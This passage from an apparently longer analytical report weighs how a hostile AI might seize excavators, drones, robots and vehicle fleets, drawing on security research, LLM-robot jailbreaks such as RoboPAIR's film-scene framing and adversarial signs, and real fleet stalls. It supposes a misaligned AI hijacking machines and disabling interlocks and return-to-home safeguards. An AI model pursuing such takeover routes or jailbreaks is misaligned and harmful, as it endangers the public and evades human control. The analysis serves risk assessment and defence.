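Suppose an AI is setting up the kind of headquarters Karnofsky described, and needs a trench for a power cable. The trench is to be 50 metres long, 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres deep. The AI has seized a 20-tonne excavator fitted for remote operation, which is standing on a building site 10 kilometres away. Digging out 75 cubic metres of ordinary soil takes such a machine perhaps an hour or two, and the AI could do that part itself. The rest of the job looks like this:

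1. Somebody turns on the battery, which operators often disconnect overnight. Unless the remote equipment includes a starter, somebody also turns the key and releases the lever that locks the hydraulics.
2. A driver brings a low-loader, gets the excavator onto it, chains it down and takes it to the new site. The excavator could make the journey on its own tracks in about two hours, tearing up the road in full view of everyone.
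3. A surveyor marks the line and scans the ground for buried pipes and cables, since maps of these are often incomplete.
4. A mechanic checks the oil and hoses, greases the joints and makes sure the right bucket is on. Some machines can change buckets from the controls, provided that the right one is lying within reach.
5. While the AI digs, somebody wipes mud off the cameras and deals with whatever the bucket can't, such as an old concrete foundation.
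6. Workers pump out water and prop up the sides if the soil is loose. If there is no room beside the trench, lorry drivers take the soil away.
7. Somebody delivers diesel, on a longer job about once a day, and replaces hoses when they burst.
8. Electricians lay and connect the cable. The excavator can push the soil back in, and somebody with a compactor firms it down.

The owner would also have to fail to notice that the excavator was missing, even though it costs more than most cars and reports its own position. A driverless lorry could do part of step 2, and better robots might one day do steps 4 and 5. For now, the AI would need a crew of at least half a dozen people, and they could hire an excavator with an operator from a plant-hire company for a modest daily fee instead of hacking one.

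An AI that is only trying to break something doesn't need most of the list. For example, if an excavator is already running beside a gas main while its operator is at lunch, nobody has to move it, fuel it or lay a cable.

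## Security tests on commercial drones and other mobile robots

A drone can fly to its target, while an excavator has to be taken there by lorry. Drones are designed to take flight commands from a distance, so an intruder who gets access to the right link may immediately have the drive grade of control, often with live video. The link can be the drone's radio, its ground station or dock, or the operator's cloud account.

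### By radio, from nearby

DJI, a Chinese company, makes most of the world's small drones. *CVE-2026-78306*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a weakness in 16 DJI models, from the Neo to the Mavic 4 Pro. Anyone within Bluetooth range could change the drone's Wi-Fi settings without logging in. That could cut off the pilot in mid-flight, and it might let the attacker send flight commands. The entry includes no report of anyone doing this to a drone in the air, and a drone at working height is often beyond Bluetooth range of the ground.

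A similar gap affects PX4, open-source flight software that many makers build on. DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* reports that commercial inspection and logistics drones use it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) explains that PX4 does not check who sent a command unless someone turns on message signing, and that an outsider who reaches the command interface could take over the drone's computer. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the American cyber security agency, lists transport, emergency services and defence suppliers among the users. An attacker has to be near the drone if its commands travel by short-range radio, but not if the operator sends them over a mobile network without further protection. GCVE's record listed no known attacks when it came out in March.

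Other attacks require physical access to the drone. ASIS International's *Flight Path Compromised* reports that in 2023 the security firm IOActive tried to find a way to take full control of a drone by disturbing its chips with electromagnetic pulses. This method requires time alone with the aircraft, so an AI without an accomplice would have little use for it.

### From the ground station or the cloud

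A ground station is an ordinary computer, and if it is online, an intruder can attack it from anywhere. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey, warns that an attack on a fleet's dispatch system could change the behaviour of every drone on its network. One of its examples is malware that recorded keystrokes in a ground control unit for American military drones flying over Iraq and Afghanistan. The malware got into a guarded ground station, but recording keystrokes is much less than controlling the aircraft.

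Docks make the ground computer easier to reach. The American company Skydio sells a dock that connects through a cable, 5G or the Starlink satellite network and can launch a drone in under 20 seconds, Army Recognition reports. Skydio's *Datasheet Dock for X10D* advertises flying from a browser with nobody on site. An intruder with a pilot's login could presumably do the same.

The best-known leak from a police drone fleet exposed video and data but no flight controls, so it belongs in the read grade. For about six months, five of the San Francisco police's Skydio drones sent live colour and thermal video to a web address that anyone could open, along with the drones' locations and the names and email addresses of six pilots. According to DroneXL (2026), two outside researchers found the leak, one of them Sam Curry, who had audited the carmakers' servers. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry,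 wrote in *No data breach but plenty we can do better* that the police had created a sharing link that lasted a year and had no PIN, and that nobody had hacked the company.

A flaw in DJI's servers let one person remotely control about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners in early 2026, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. A post quoted there says this control covered movement, microphones and cameras. DroneXL (2026) explains that the server checked whether a device had logged in, but not which other devices it was allowed to access. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and was already fixing it. The server behind FJDynamics' tractor kits had much the same fault.

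In 2018, Check Point Research found that attackers could use a malicious link on DJI's user forum to steal logins that also opened FlightHub, the company's platform for managing drone fleets. DJI fixed the flaw, and there was no sign that anyone else had used it. Fortune (2018) reported that hackers might have been able to take control of drones this way. At the time, FlightHub mostly helped pilots manage and record their flights. Its successor can fly dock-based drones remotely, so a stolen login would be more useful to an attacker today.

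None of these tests involved a delivery or spraying fleet. At delivery companies, a few staff typically supervise many aircraft through central servers. The accounts of people who can change a route are therefore probably a weak point there too, though this is an inference from how the systems are designed.

### What a drone can carry, and for how long

The figures below are approximate makers' figures for good conditions.

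| | Delivery drone (Wing's standard model) | Dock-based drone (DJI Matrice 4D) | Spraying drone (DJI Agras T40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 15 minutes for a full round trip | Up to 54 minutes | 7 minutes hovering with a full tank, 18 empty |
| Payload | 1.1 kg | About 0.2 kg beyond its cameras | 40 kg of liquid |
| Range | About 10 km each way | About 10 km from the dock | About 2 km from the pilot |
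| Loading | Shop staff hand over the parcel | Nothing to load | A worker refills the tank |
| Charging | By itself, on a pad | By itself, in about half an hour | A worker swaps the battery |

The spraying drone is the only one of the three with much strength, and it needs human help every few minutes. The dock-based drone can operate for weeks without anyone touching it, but it can lift very little.

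Ramming things with drones would not achieve much. A 1.5-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A fully loaded T40, which weighs about 90 kilograms, has 4.5 kilojoules at 36 kilometres an hour, and a two-kilogram drone at 72 kilometres an hour has 0.4. The T40 could kill a person it hit, and the small drone could injure one, but neither would get through a wall. A large number of drones could not lift a heavier load than one drone can unless somebody tied them all to it. Drones do so much damage in wars because soldiers fit explosives to them. In RAND's port scenario, fitting explosives is also the step that would need human accomplices.

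An intruder would do better to use what is already on board. A spraying drone may be carrying 40 litres of pesticide loaded by a farm worker. A dock-based drone has good cameras, which would provide the view of the surroundings that the people who took over single cars lacked. A hostile AI might find a police drone more useful for watching an area than as a weapon.

### Return-to-home, geofences and lost signals

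A geofence is a boundary on a map that the flight software prevents the drone from crossing. Return-to-home is a function that flies the drone back to a stored point when the battery runs low or the radio link drops. On many models, the operator can instead set the drone to land, hover or continue its planned route if the link drops. An attacker who only jams the radio will therefore often cause the drone to fly home.

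Someone with command access may be able to defeat these safeguards without changing the firmware, the software built into the drone. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that PX4 and ArduPilot, the other big open-source autopilot, let users set the home point and the geofence over the same kind of link that carries flight commands. Whoever controls that link can change where the drone returns to.

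The safeguards also fail without an attacker. Liang and colleagues had AI agents search both autopilots for logic errors and test them in simulators, and confirmed 105 previously unreported errors. PX4 sometimes kept flying after a command to pause. Changing the home point's altitude mid-flight could leave the drone circling a waypoint it had already passed. Other errors let a drone enter restricted airspace.

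Changing a drone's firmware may disable all three safeguards, because they are part of it, but only if the drone will run the altered version. OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit security group, recommends preventing this with secure boot, the same start-up check that protects some car control units. Drones with open-source autopilots often lack secure boot, since many owners want to install their own firmware. Around 2017, hobbyists and small firms were selling modifications that removed the height limits and no-fly zones from DJI drones. Since January 2025, DJI has shown most pilots in the United States a warning instead of enforcing no-fly zones, so an intruder there may not need to disable them.

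Repairing a tampered drone could be difficult. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), a notice from Spain's cyber security institute, describes DJI drones that shared one built-in password for a file service. An attacker on the drone's internal network could fill its storage, which would stop it keeping flight records and might block later firmware updates, even after a factory reset.

### A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

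IOActive first tested robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen machines, including unsigned updates and network services that required no login. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of three newer consumer products: a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps the wearer walk) and a HOBOT window cleaner. The tests found the same classes of flaw as in 2017. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both had unsigned firmware updates and accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range.

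In the study behind the review, published in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report 38 flaws. An AI agent guided by people did much of the searching. Of the three machines, the lawnmower is the most interesting for a remote attacker. Starting from one mower, the team reached the maker's server, counted 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They do not report moving a stranger's mower, but an attacker who had the shared password from one machine could send commands to the others from anywhere.

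In places, IOActive's summary claims more than the study showed. It describes 177 exoskeleton commands that anyone could run without authentication from up to 70 metres away. The team found the 177 commands by reading the code of the exoskeleton's app, and took the 70-metre range from the datasheet for the Bluetooth module in a different robot, a window cleaner. They did not confirm a flaw that might reverse the exoskeleton's motors. The evidence on the window cleaner is stronger, because the team sent it 16 commands without logging in, including some that control its motors. An attacker in range could probably switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window, and it could fall on whatever was underneath.

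The claims about speed are also somewhat overstated. Both texts describe AI doing in hours what once took months, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate 33 hours for human experts and about seven for the AI, which is a useful saving but not a revolutionary one. They did not measure either time under controlled conditions. Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that built the AI agent, also develops defences for robots.

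Makers may not fix reported flaws quickly. Hypershell responded to the report by saying it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Two of the six makers in the 2017 review promised fixes that never came.

### One robot infecting the next

The Jeep and Kenworth teams warned that an infection might spread between vehicles, and researchers in Shanghai have apparently made one spread between robots. At a security conference in late 2025, they used a spoken command to take over a G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and had it hit a mannequin over the head. The same exploit then spread to other robots nearby, according to *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) by the investment firm Activant Capital. This result is important, but the evidence for it is thin, because Activant relies on a report in the South China Morning Post and gives neither the number of robots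 infected nor the distance between them.

Unitree's robots had a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi, and every unit had the same built-in keys. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre report in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that the flaw gave an attacker full control of a G1's computer, though they called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) says an infected robot could pass this exploit to other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range.

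Such an infection could spread through a warehouse or a university laboratory, where robots are close together, without anyone accessing a fleet server. It would have trouble crossing a city where the next robot is two kilometres away and switched off. The infection in Shanghai also spread an exploit, not an AI program that copied itself. A G1 runs for about two hours before someone has to change or charge its battery.

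### Tricking a robot with words

Some newer robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn requests into actions. Anyone who can talk to such a robot may be able to misuse it without breaking into anything.

In 2024, a group that included researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model writes a prompt and uses the robot's replies to revise it until the robot complies. Another model checks that the robot could physically do what the prompt asks. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time against a Unitree robot dog, a wheeled robot and a self-driving simulator. One tactic was to present the request as a scene for an action series. The robot dog looked for good places to set off a bomb, and the driving system accepted an instruction to run into simulated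 pedestrians.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes tests in which robots refused an order to hit someone but complied when the researchers wrote the request as film dialogue. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys similar attacks, including one that uses spoken requests.

Text in a robot's surroundings can also be used to attack it. For a study described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, Luis Burbano and colleagues optimised the wording, colour and position of signs that a robot's camera would read. In simulation, the signs led a drone making an emergency landing to select a crowded roof over an empty one in 68.1% of trials, and in 92% with a more realistic simulator. A real robot car followed printed signs more than 87% of the time, and carried on towards an obstacle it had recognised. Bell (2026),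 in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, describes a related attack that uses a patterned umbrella to draw a tracking drone close enough to catch with a net.

These results are serious for anyone planning to let a language model control a machine such as a forklift, but for now they matter less for seizing many machines at once. Some of the attacks need a person on site to put up a printed sign or hold an umbrella. Sending a prompt remotely usually requires access to the robot's account, and few commercial drones or road vehicles are controlled by a language model. If robots controlled by language models become common, a misaligned AI might have a simpler route to seizing them, because it could be the model they already run on.

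Barez wants safety layers that work even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a related safeguard called LEASH, which puts a separate decision model between the planner and the robot to check the task and each proposed action. On 92 simulated tasks, LEASH cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 11.23% to zero when GPT-6 Astra did the planning, and from 61.23% to 12.68% with GPT-6 Luna. The paper also cautions that defences tend to be specific to the attacks they were built for.

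### American restrictions on foreign drones

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve any radio device before it is sold in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and their critical parts. Mondaq's *FCC Covered List Expansions* reports that the security determination behind the decision cited drug smuggling, unidentified drones over military bases and the danger to crowds at events such as the World Cup. Thubron's *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US* quotes the FCC as also saying that foreign equipment "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations over US territory".

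Smuggling and flights over bases depend on who is flying, and an American drone would work just as well for either. The worry about destructive operations is more relevant to hijacked fleets, because a government with power over a drone maker could get its own code into an official update, like the insider engineer at a carmaker. The concern is reasonable in principle, but DJI complained that nobody had released the information behind the decision. The tests described above found careless design rather than hidden commands, including in products from Skydio, which is American, and in PX4, which CISA lists as Swiss.

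The FCC has since loosened the rules in some ways and tightened them in others. In January 2026 it exempted drones on a Pentagon list of vetted models and those with more than 65% American components by cost, both until January 2027 (Mondaq, *The Federal Communications Commission Bans Foreign-Made Drones And Drone Components*). In July it added foreign-made advanced robots to the ban (ExecutiveGov, *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval*). That month it also proposed to stop the import and marketing of already-approved drones from nine companies, including XAG, which makes spraying drones. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes how the proposal would affect DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or aerosol systems. In November the Pentagon opposed requests from DJI and its Chinese rival Autel to reconsider the ban (Cole, 2026,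 *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*).

Even if the FCC adopts the July proposal, people may keep flying the drones they own, as sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes. The ban therefore affects which drones an intruder will find in American docks and barns in five years much more than which are there now.

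## What happened when deployed fleets were locked, broken or stalled

Security researchers usually stop once they have proved that an attack works, so their tests rarely show what happens to a whole fleet afterwards or how long recovery takes. A few real events do. In 2022 somebody remotely locked a shipment of stolen tractors. In October 2025 a carmaker accidentally cut the power of its own hybrids, and two months later a blackout left driverless taxis standing in the middle of San Francisco. No AI attacked anything in these cases, and only the first involved an enemy. But each time, software stopped many machines, and people had to work out how to move them again.

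### The tractors from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, stole 27 farm machines from Agrotek-Invest, an authorised John Deere dealer. They shipped most of the machines to Chechnya, 700 miles away, and found that they would not work. According to *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), unidentified Ukrainians had disabled the equipment, worth about $5 million, and the dealership had tracked it by GPS.

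Accounts differ on who sent the lock command. The article says the dealership did, while Precision Farming Dealer says John Deere did. This matters because a manufacturer can protect one set of credentials more easily than a set at every dealer, and researchers have repeatedly got into carmakers' systems through dealer websites.

The article traces the lock to VIN-locking, a car-industry practice that gives only authorised technicians the codes to work on a machine's internal network. American farmers who wanted to repair their own tractors had been getting around it with cracked Deere software bought from Ukraine, so some people already knew how to undo such restrictions. The Russians had reportedly found consultants who would try, though it is unclear whether the attempt succeeded. The consultants had physical access to the machines and plenty of time, as Sick Codes did when jailbreaking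 a Deere display, so the lock may only have delayed the thieves.

The lock made the tractors useless for a while to the people who had them, though it could not get the tractors back. A maker could also lock tractors that an AI had hijacked, if the maker still controlled its own server and the AI had not altered the software that carries out the lock.

The article also discusses whether an attacker could disable a whole country's tractors. The writer Cory Doctorow thought that even moderately skilled hackers might get hold of Deere's tool. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, thought they would have to break into one of the big makers and even then attack farm by farm, which would be slow. Fulton was probably right that they would have to break into a maker, but his claim that they would have to go farm by farm looks doubtful, because in 2025 one open server was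 found to accept commands for every connected FJDynamics steering kit.

### Buses in a disused mine

A bus company may not want its supplier to have the power that the Ukrainians used. In summer 2025 Ruter, which runs about half of Norway's public transport, tested what the makers of two electric buses could do to them remotely. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a disused mine, where no mobile signal could reach them.

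The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, unlike the VDL bus. Yutong also had access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concludes in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that anyone had used this access to stop a bus. According to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), Ruter also said that nobody could drive the buses remotely and that their cameras had no internet connection.

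Some people exaggerated Ruter's findings. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) corrects a German outlet's claim that 850 Norwegian buses were under remote control from China. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reproduces a social media post claiming that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses, which nothing in Ruter's findings supports. The Danish transport company Movia, by contrast, said the tests had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. That agrees with Ruter if "control" means driving, but not if it includes switching the bus off.

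Yutong called remote control technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's assurance that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. That assurance is weak protection against an intruder on the update server, who would not seek approval. In January 2026, British investigators agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible but found no evidence that anyone had done it, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute.

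Ruter's experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since fixed them. This finding got less attention than the SIM card but is more relevant to a hostile AI, because such flaws can give an intruder the maker's access, whatever the maker intends.

The Yutong buses were easy to isolate because their internal systems were only loosely connected and everything important went through one link. Ruter could cut the maker off by removing the SIM card, as Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* explains. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals so its staff could inspect updates before the buses received them. Its experts compared the buses to a car from 2016 and expected isolation to get harder as buses gain driver aids and start to drive themselves.

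A bus's exposure also depends on how its operator runs it. England has about 600 Yutong buses, and garages install the updates, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Singapore's transport authority said its existing Yutong buses did not support over-the-air updates.

In August 2026 Norway proposed limiting public purchases of buses from countries with which it has no security agreement, including China. The following month, the accountancy firm EY audited seven Chinese and European bus suppliers for Movia. Yutong told The Straits Times, in *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, that it had scored top marks on several benchmarks, including compliance with UN cyber security standards. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the argument, because the UN rules let makers keep their remote access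 as long as they protect it.

The United States has also restricted where the technology comes from. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars the sale of new passenger vehicles whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on connectivity hardware follows for the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell connected cars in the country, even ones built there. Waymo told Senator Markey that it strongly supports the rule.

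As issued, the rule covers vehicles up to about 4.5 tonnes, which leaves out city buses and heavy trucks. It also does not apply to tractors. The rule reduces the leverage a foreign government could have through a supplier, but it would do much less to prevent an AI from breaking into an American carmaker's server, or to prevent a mistake by the carmaker itself.

### A bad update to 24,000 Jeeps

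On 10 October 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Electrek reported that some owners could not get their cars to run and had them towed to dealers, while others suddenly lost power on the road. Several dealers did not know about the update.

The update changed the telematics unit, which does not control propulsion. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), a form that the company filed with the American road safety agency, the telematics unit exchanges messages with the control unit that manages the hybrid drive, and incomplete messages could make that control unit restart. If it restarted while the car was moving, the car could lose power without warning.

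Nobody had sent the drive a command to stop. This weakens the case for relying on a gateway to keep dangerous commands out, because even a gateway that blocks every forbidden message might not protect a control unit that fails when an expected message arrives incomplete. It also makes Kaspersky's claim that an intruder could switch off engines through a carmaker's telematics units a little more believable, though Kaspersky described a different fault in a different company's cars.

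The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. By 15 October, the company knew of 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, and the safety agency had received more than 200 complaints. Even if each came from a different car, they would cover only about 2% of the recalled vehicles, though many owners presumably didn't report the problem. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

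The company received the first reports on Friday, the day of the update. It opened an investigation the following Tuesday, when regulators in the United States and Canada contacted it about complaints and posts in online forums. On Thursday it decided that the cars had a safety defect, and it filed the recall the next day. By then it had stopped the loss of power by changing a policy on its own servers, but a permanent repair was still in development.

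One change on a server therefore helped thousands of cars within a week, much as Sprint's block had protected the hacked Jeeps in 2015.

A bad update can also do damage that cannot be repaired remotely. Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patchlings* that an ordinary update erases a control unit's memory before writing the new software, so the unit may never start again if the power fails in between. Makers can fit enough memory for a second copy of the software, but this costs more and does not remove the risk entirely. Liu and colleagues also note that safety checks on a new version can take months, which would delay the repair.

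Cars with dead control units have to go to a garage. If a brand had 2,000 dealers and each repaired ten cars a day (both figures are illustrative), they would need 50 days to repair a million cars.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had more than 800 driverless cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

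Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it also asks a remote agent to confirm that going ahead is the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But so many cars requested confirmation at around the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped with the early part of the blackout but got into difficulty as it continued into the evening.

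The times below come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on the mayor's text messages, and from the city's complaint-line records in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that its cars are still serving the city |
| 4:30 pm | Start of a run of 20 complaints about Waymos blocking traffic |
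| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| 6:00 pm | Waymo pauses its service |
| Before 7:00 pm | Waymo clears the places the mayor has listed, according to its chief executive |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor so, and apologises for the delay |
| Just after 10:00 pm | End of the run of complaints |

Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during San Francisco's December power outage, according to Waymo data that city officials cited in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That can't be right if Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, in which case many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo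 added in a filing with California's utilities commission that the total included stops for ordinary reasons, such as congestion or another driver's behaviour.

People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including two that fire or police crews moved. If each retrieval followed a separate long stop, about 4% of the long stops ended with a person moving the car. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and robotaxis got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

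### Why remote staff could not just drive the cars

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of human agents. The system picks an available agent certified for that type of question. The car checks the agent's reply against its own sensors before using or rejecting it. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the cars resolve most questions themselves before anyone replies.

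About half of the 70 or so agents on duty work in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Only a specially trained American team handles crashes and other complicated events.

A pool like this works well until requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue then will wait more than four minutes. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can make the cars behind them need help too.

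The same assumptions suggest that a shortage of staff was not the whole problem. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them in 50 minutes, but the blackout lasted many hours. The agents also covered other cities, and the questions came in bursts, but something else probably made the delays worse.

Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* shortly after the event that the phone network might have failed in places, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the system for sorting and assigning questions might have worked poorly once it was overloaded. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Agents would have had to free them in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes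 the stall to the loss of 5G coverage, while Waymo's own account emphasizes the backlog. Both could be true, since a car with a poor connection would also wait longer for its answer.

Waymo's agents have no steering wheel or pedals to drive the cars remotely, and even if they had, the delay would still have been a problem. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 between a car and a centre abroad. A remote driver needs the picture to arrive and the command to return, so the round trip takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, plus the driver's reaction time.

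The bigger obstacle is that there are too few people. An agent can answer questions from dozens of cars in an hour but can drive only one car at a time. With 800 cars and 70 agents, at least 730 cars would have had nobody to drive them, even if every agent had ignored the other cities. Tesla's operators, who can drive a robotaxi slowly as a last resort, would face the same limit. Tesla's system also checks the connection quality before it accepts direct control, which might rule out remote driving when the network is failing.

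An intruder with a driving program would not have this staffing problem, because a copy of the program could drive each car. The delay and the bad connections would still be problems unless the program ran inside each car.

### Clearing the streets

Waymo recovered most of its fleet with a central instruction. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve the cars that could not do this.

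City officials complained at the hearing that they had struggled to reach Waymo, in one case for almost an hour, and said that firefighters should not have to move a company's cars. Waymo accepted both points but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it had per car, or when it would add more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) had reported similar refusals in January.

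Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, although Waymo responded partly by changing the software to inform the cars of regional power cuts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup for remote staff.

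The next jam happened without a blackout, on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park after the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some of them ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks. An intruder could not have driven those cars either. The mayor then asked California for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and big events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

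### Did the cars stop only because their software told them to?

These incidents don't establish that fleets are easy to stop but hard to turn to worse uses, because the outcomes depended on how the machines were designed. Waymo's cars stood still because their designers had decided that a car should wait when its software was uncertain. Deere or its dealer could lock the tractors because somebody had built in a lock. An intruder who could sign and deliver an update could remove such rules. The altered cars might cross junctions with dead traffic lights without requesting human confirmation, and might ignore an instruction to park, so the blackout is little evidence of how such a fleet would behave.

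The Jeep hybrids are better evidence that cars don't stop only because they were designed to, since nobody wanted them to lose power on the road. A car can drive only while its sensors, computers, motors and power supply all work together, and a failure in any one of them may be enough to stop it. Even with every safety rule deleted, an intruder would find it harder to drive a car than to stop it, because driving requires keeping all of those parts working and finding a way to give the car commands, while stopping it may only require breaking whichever part is easiest to reach.

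Stopping isn't always safe, either, as the case of the delayed ambulance suggests. Smith has argued for years that the official definition of a safe fallback needs a minimum standard. In Smith's view, a car that just stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to count as fully able to operate without human help. Because these cars tend to stop, an attacker might also block streets without hacking a car, by cutting the power or the phone network. The attacker would have little control over which streets were blocked, but simulations suggest that a fairly small share of stalled cars can jam a city.

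The recoveries also depended on the companies still controlling their own servers, which let Stellantis change its server policy and Waymo command its cars to park. An operator locked out by an intruder would have to rely on people who could reach the machines, such as tow truck drivers, mechanics or, on Ruter's buses, someone to remove the SIM card.

In San Francisco, people retrieved 63 cars during about five and a half hours of complaints. At that rate, retrieving 800 would take about three days. A city facing a real attack would call in far more tow trucks than Waymo did and would not need to treat the cars gently. Cars that kept moving would be harder to catch until their batteries ran down.

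## What interlocks, overrides and emergency stops can block

Cars, tractors and excavators have built-in controls that can stop a seized machine faster than towing, such as a brake pedal or a red stop button. Makers designed most of these controls to handle faults and careless operators, not intruders. Whether a control would stop an intruder depends on what the intruder would have to change to defeat it.

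| Safeguard | Example | What an intruder would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A steering motor too weak to overpower the driver | The motor |
| Separate hardware | A hydraulic line from pedal to brakes; a stop button wired into the power supply | Pipes, wires or valves, usually by hand |
| Separate safety computer | A controller that shuts a machine down when a sensor reading is dangerous | The software on a second computer |
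| Rule in the same software | A speed above which a car ignores a parking command | Only the software the intruder already controls |

Taking over a machine's control software is enough to disable the safety rules written into that software, but not the protections outside it. The low-speed conditions that limited the Jeep researchers were rules in the software, and so is a drone's return-to-home function. Disabling a separate safety computer requires a second break-in, and disabling a protection that relies on a wire or a pipe normally requires someone with tools.

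### Pedals, wheels, switches and buttons

In most cars, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes, and a booster multiplies the driver's force. If the booster fails, the driver can still brake, though weakly. But the pipes pass through the antilock braking unit, whose valves release pressure at a wheel that is about to lock. Malicious software on that unit could release pressure the driver needs. The Jeep Greenberg was driving had this hydraulic connection, but it still slid into a ditch while he pumped the pedal.

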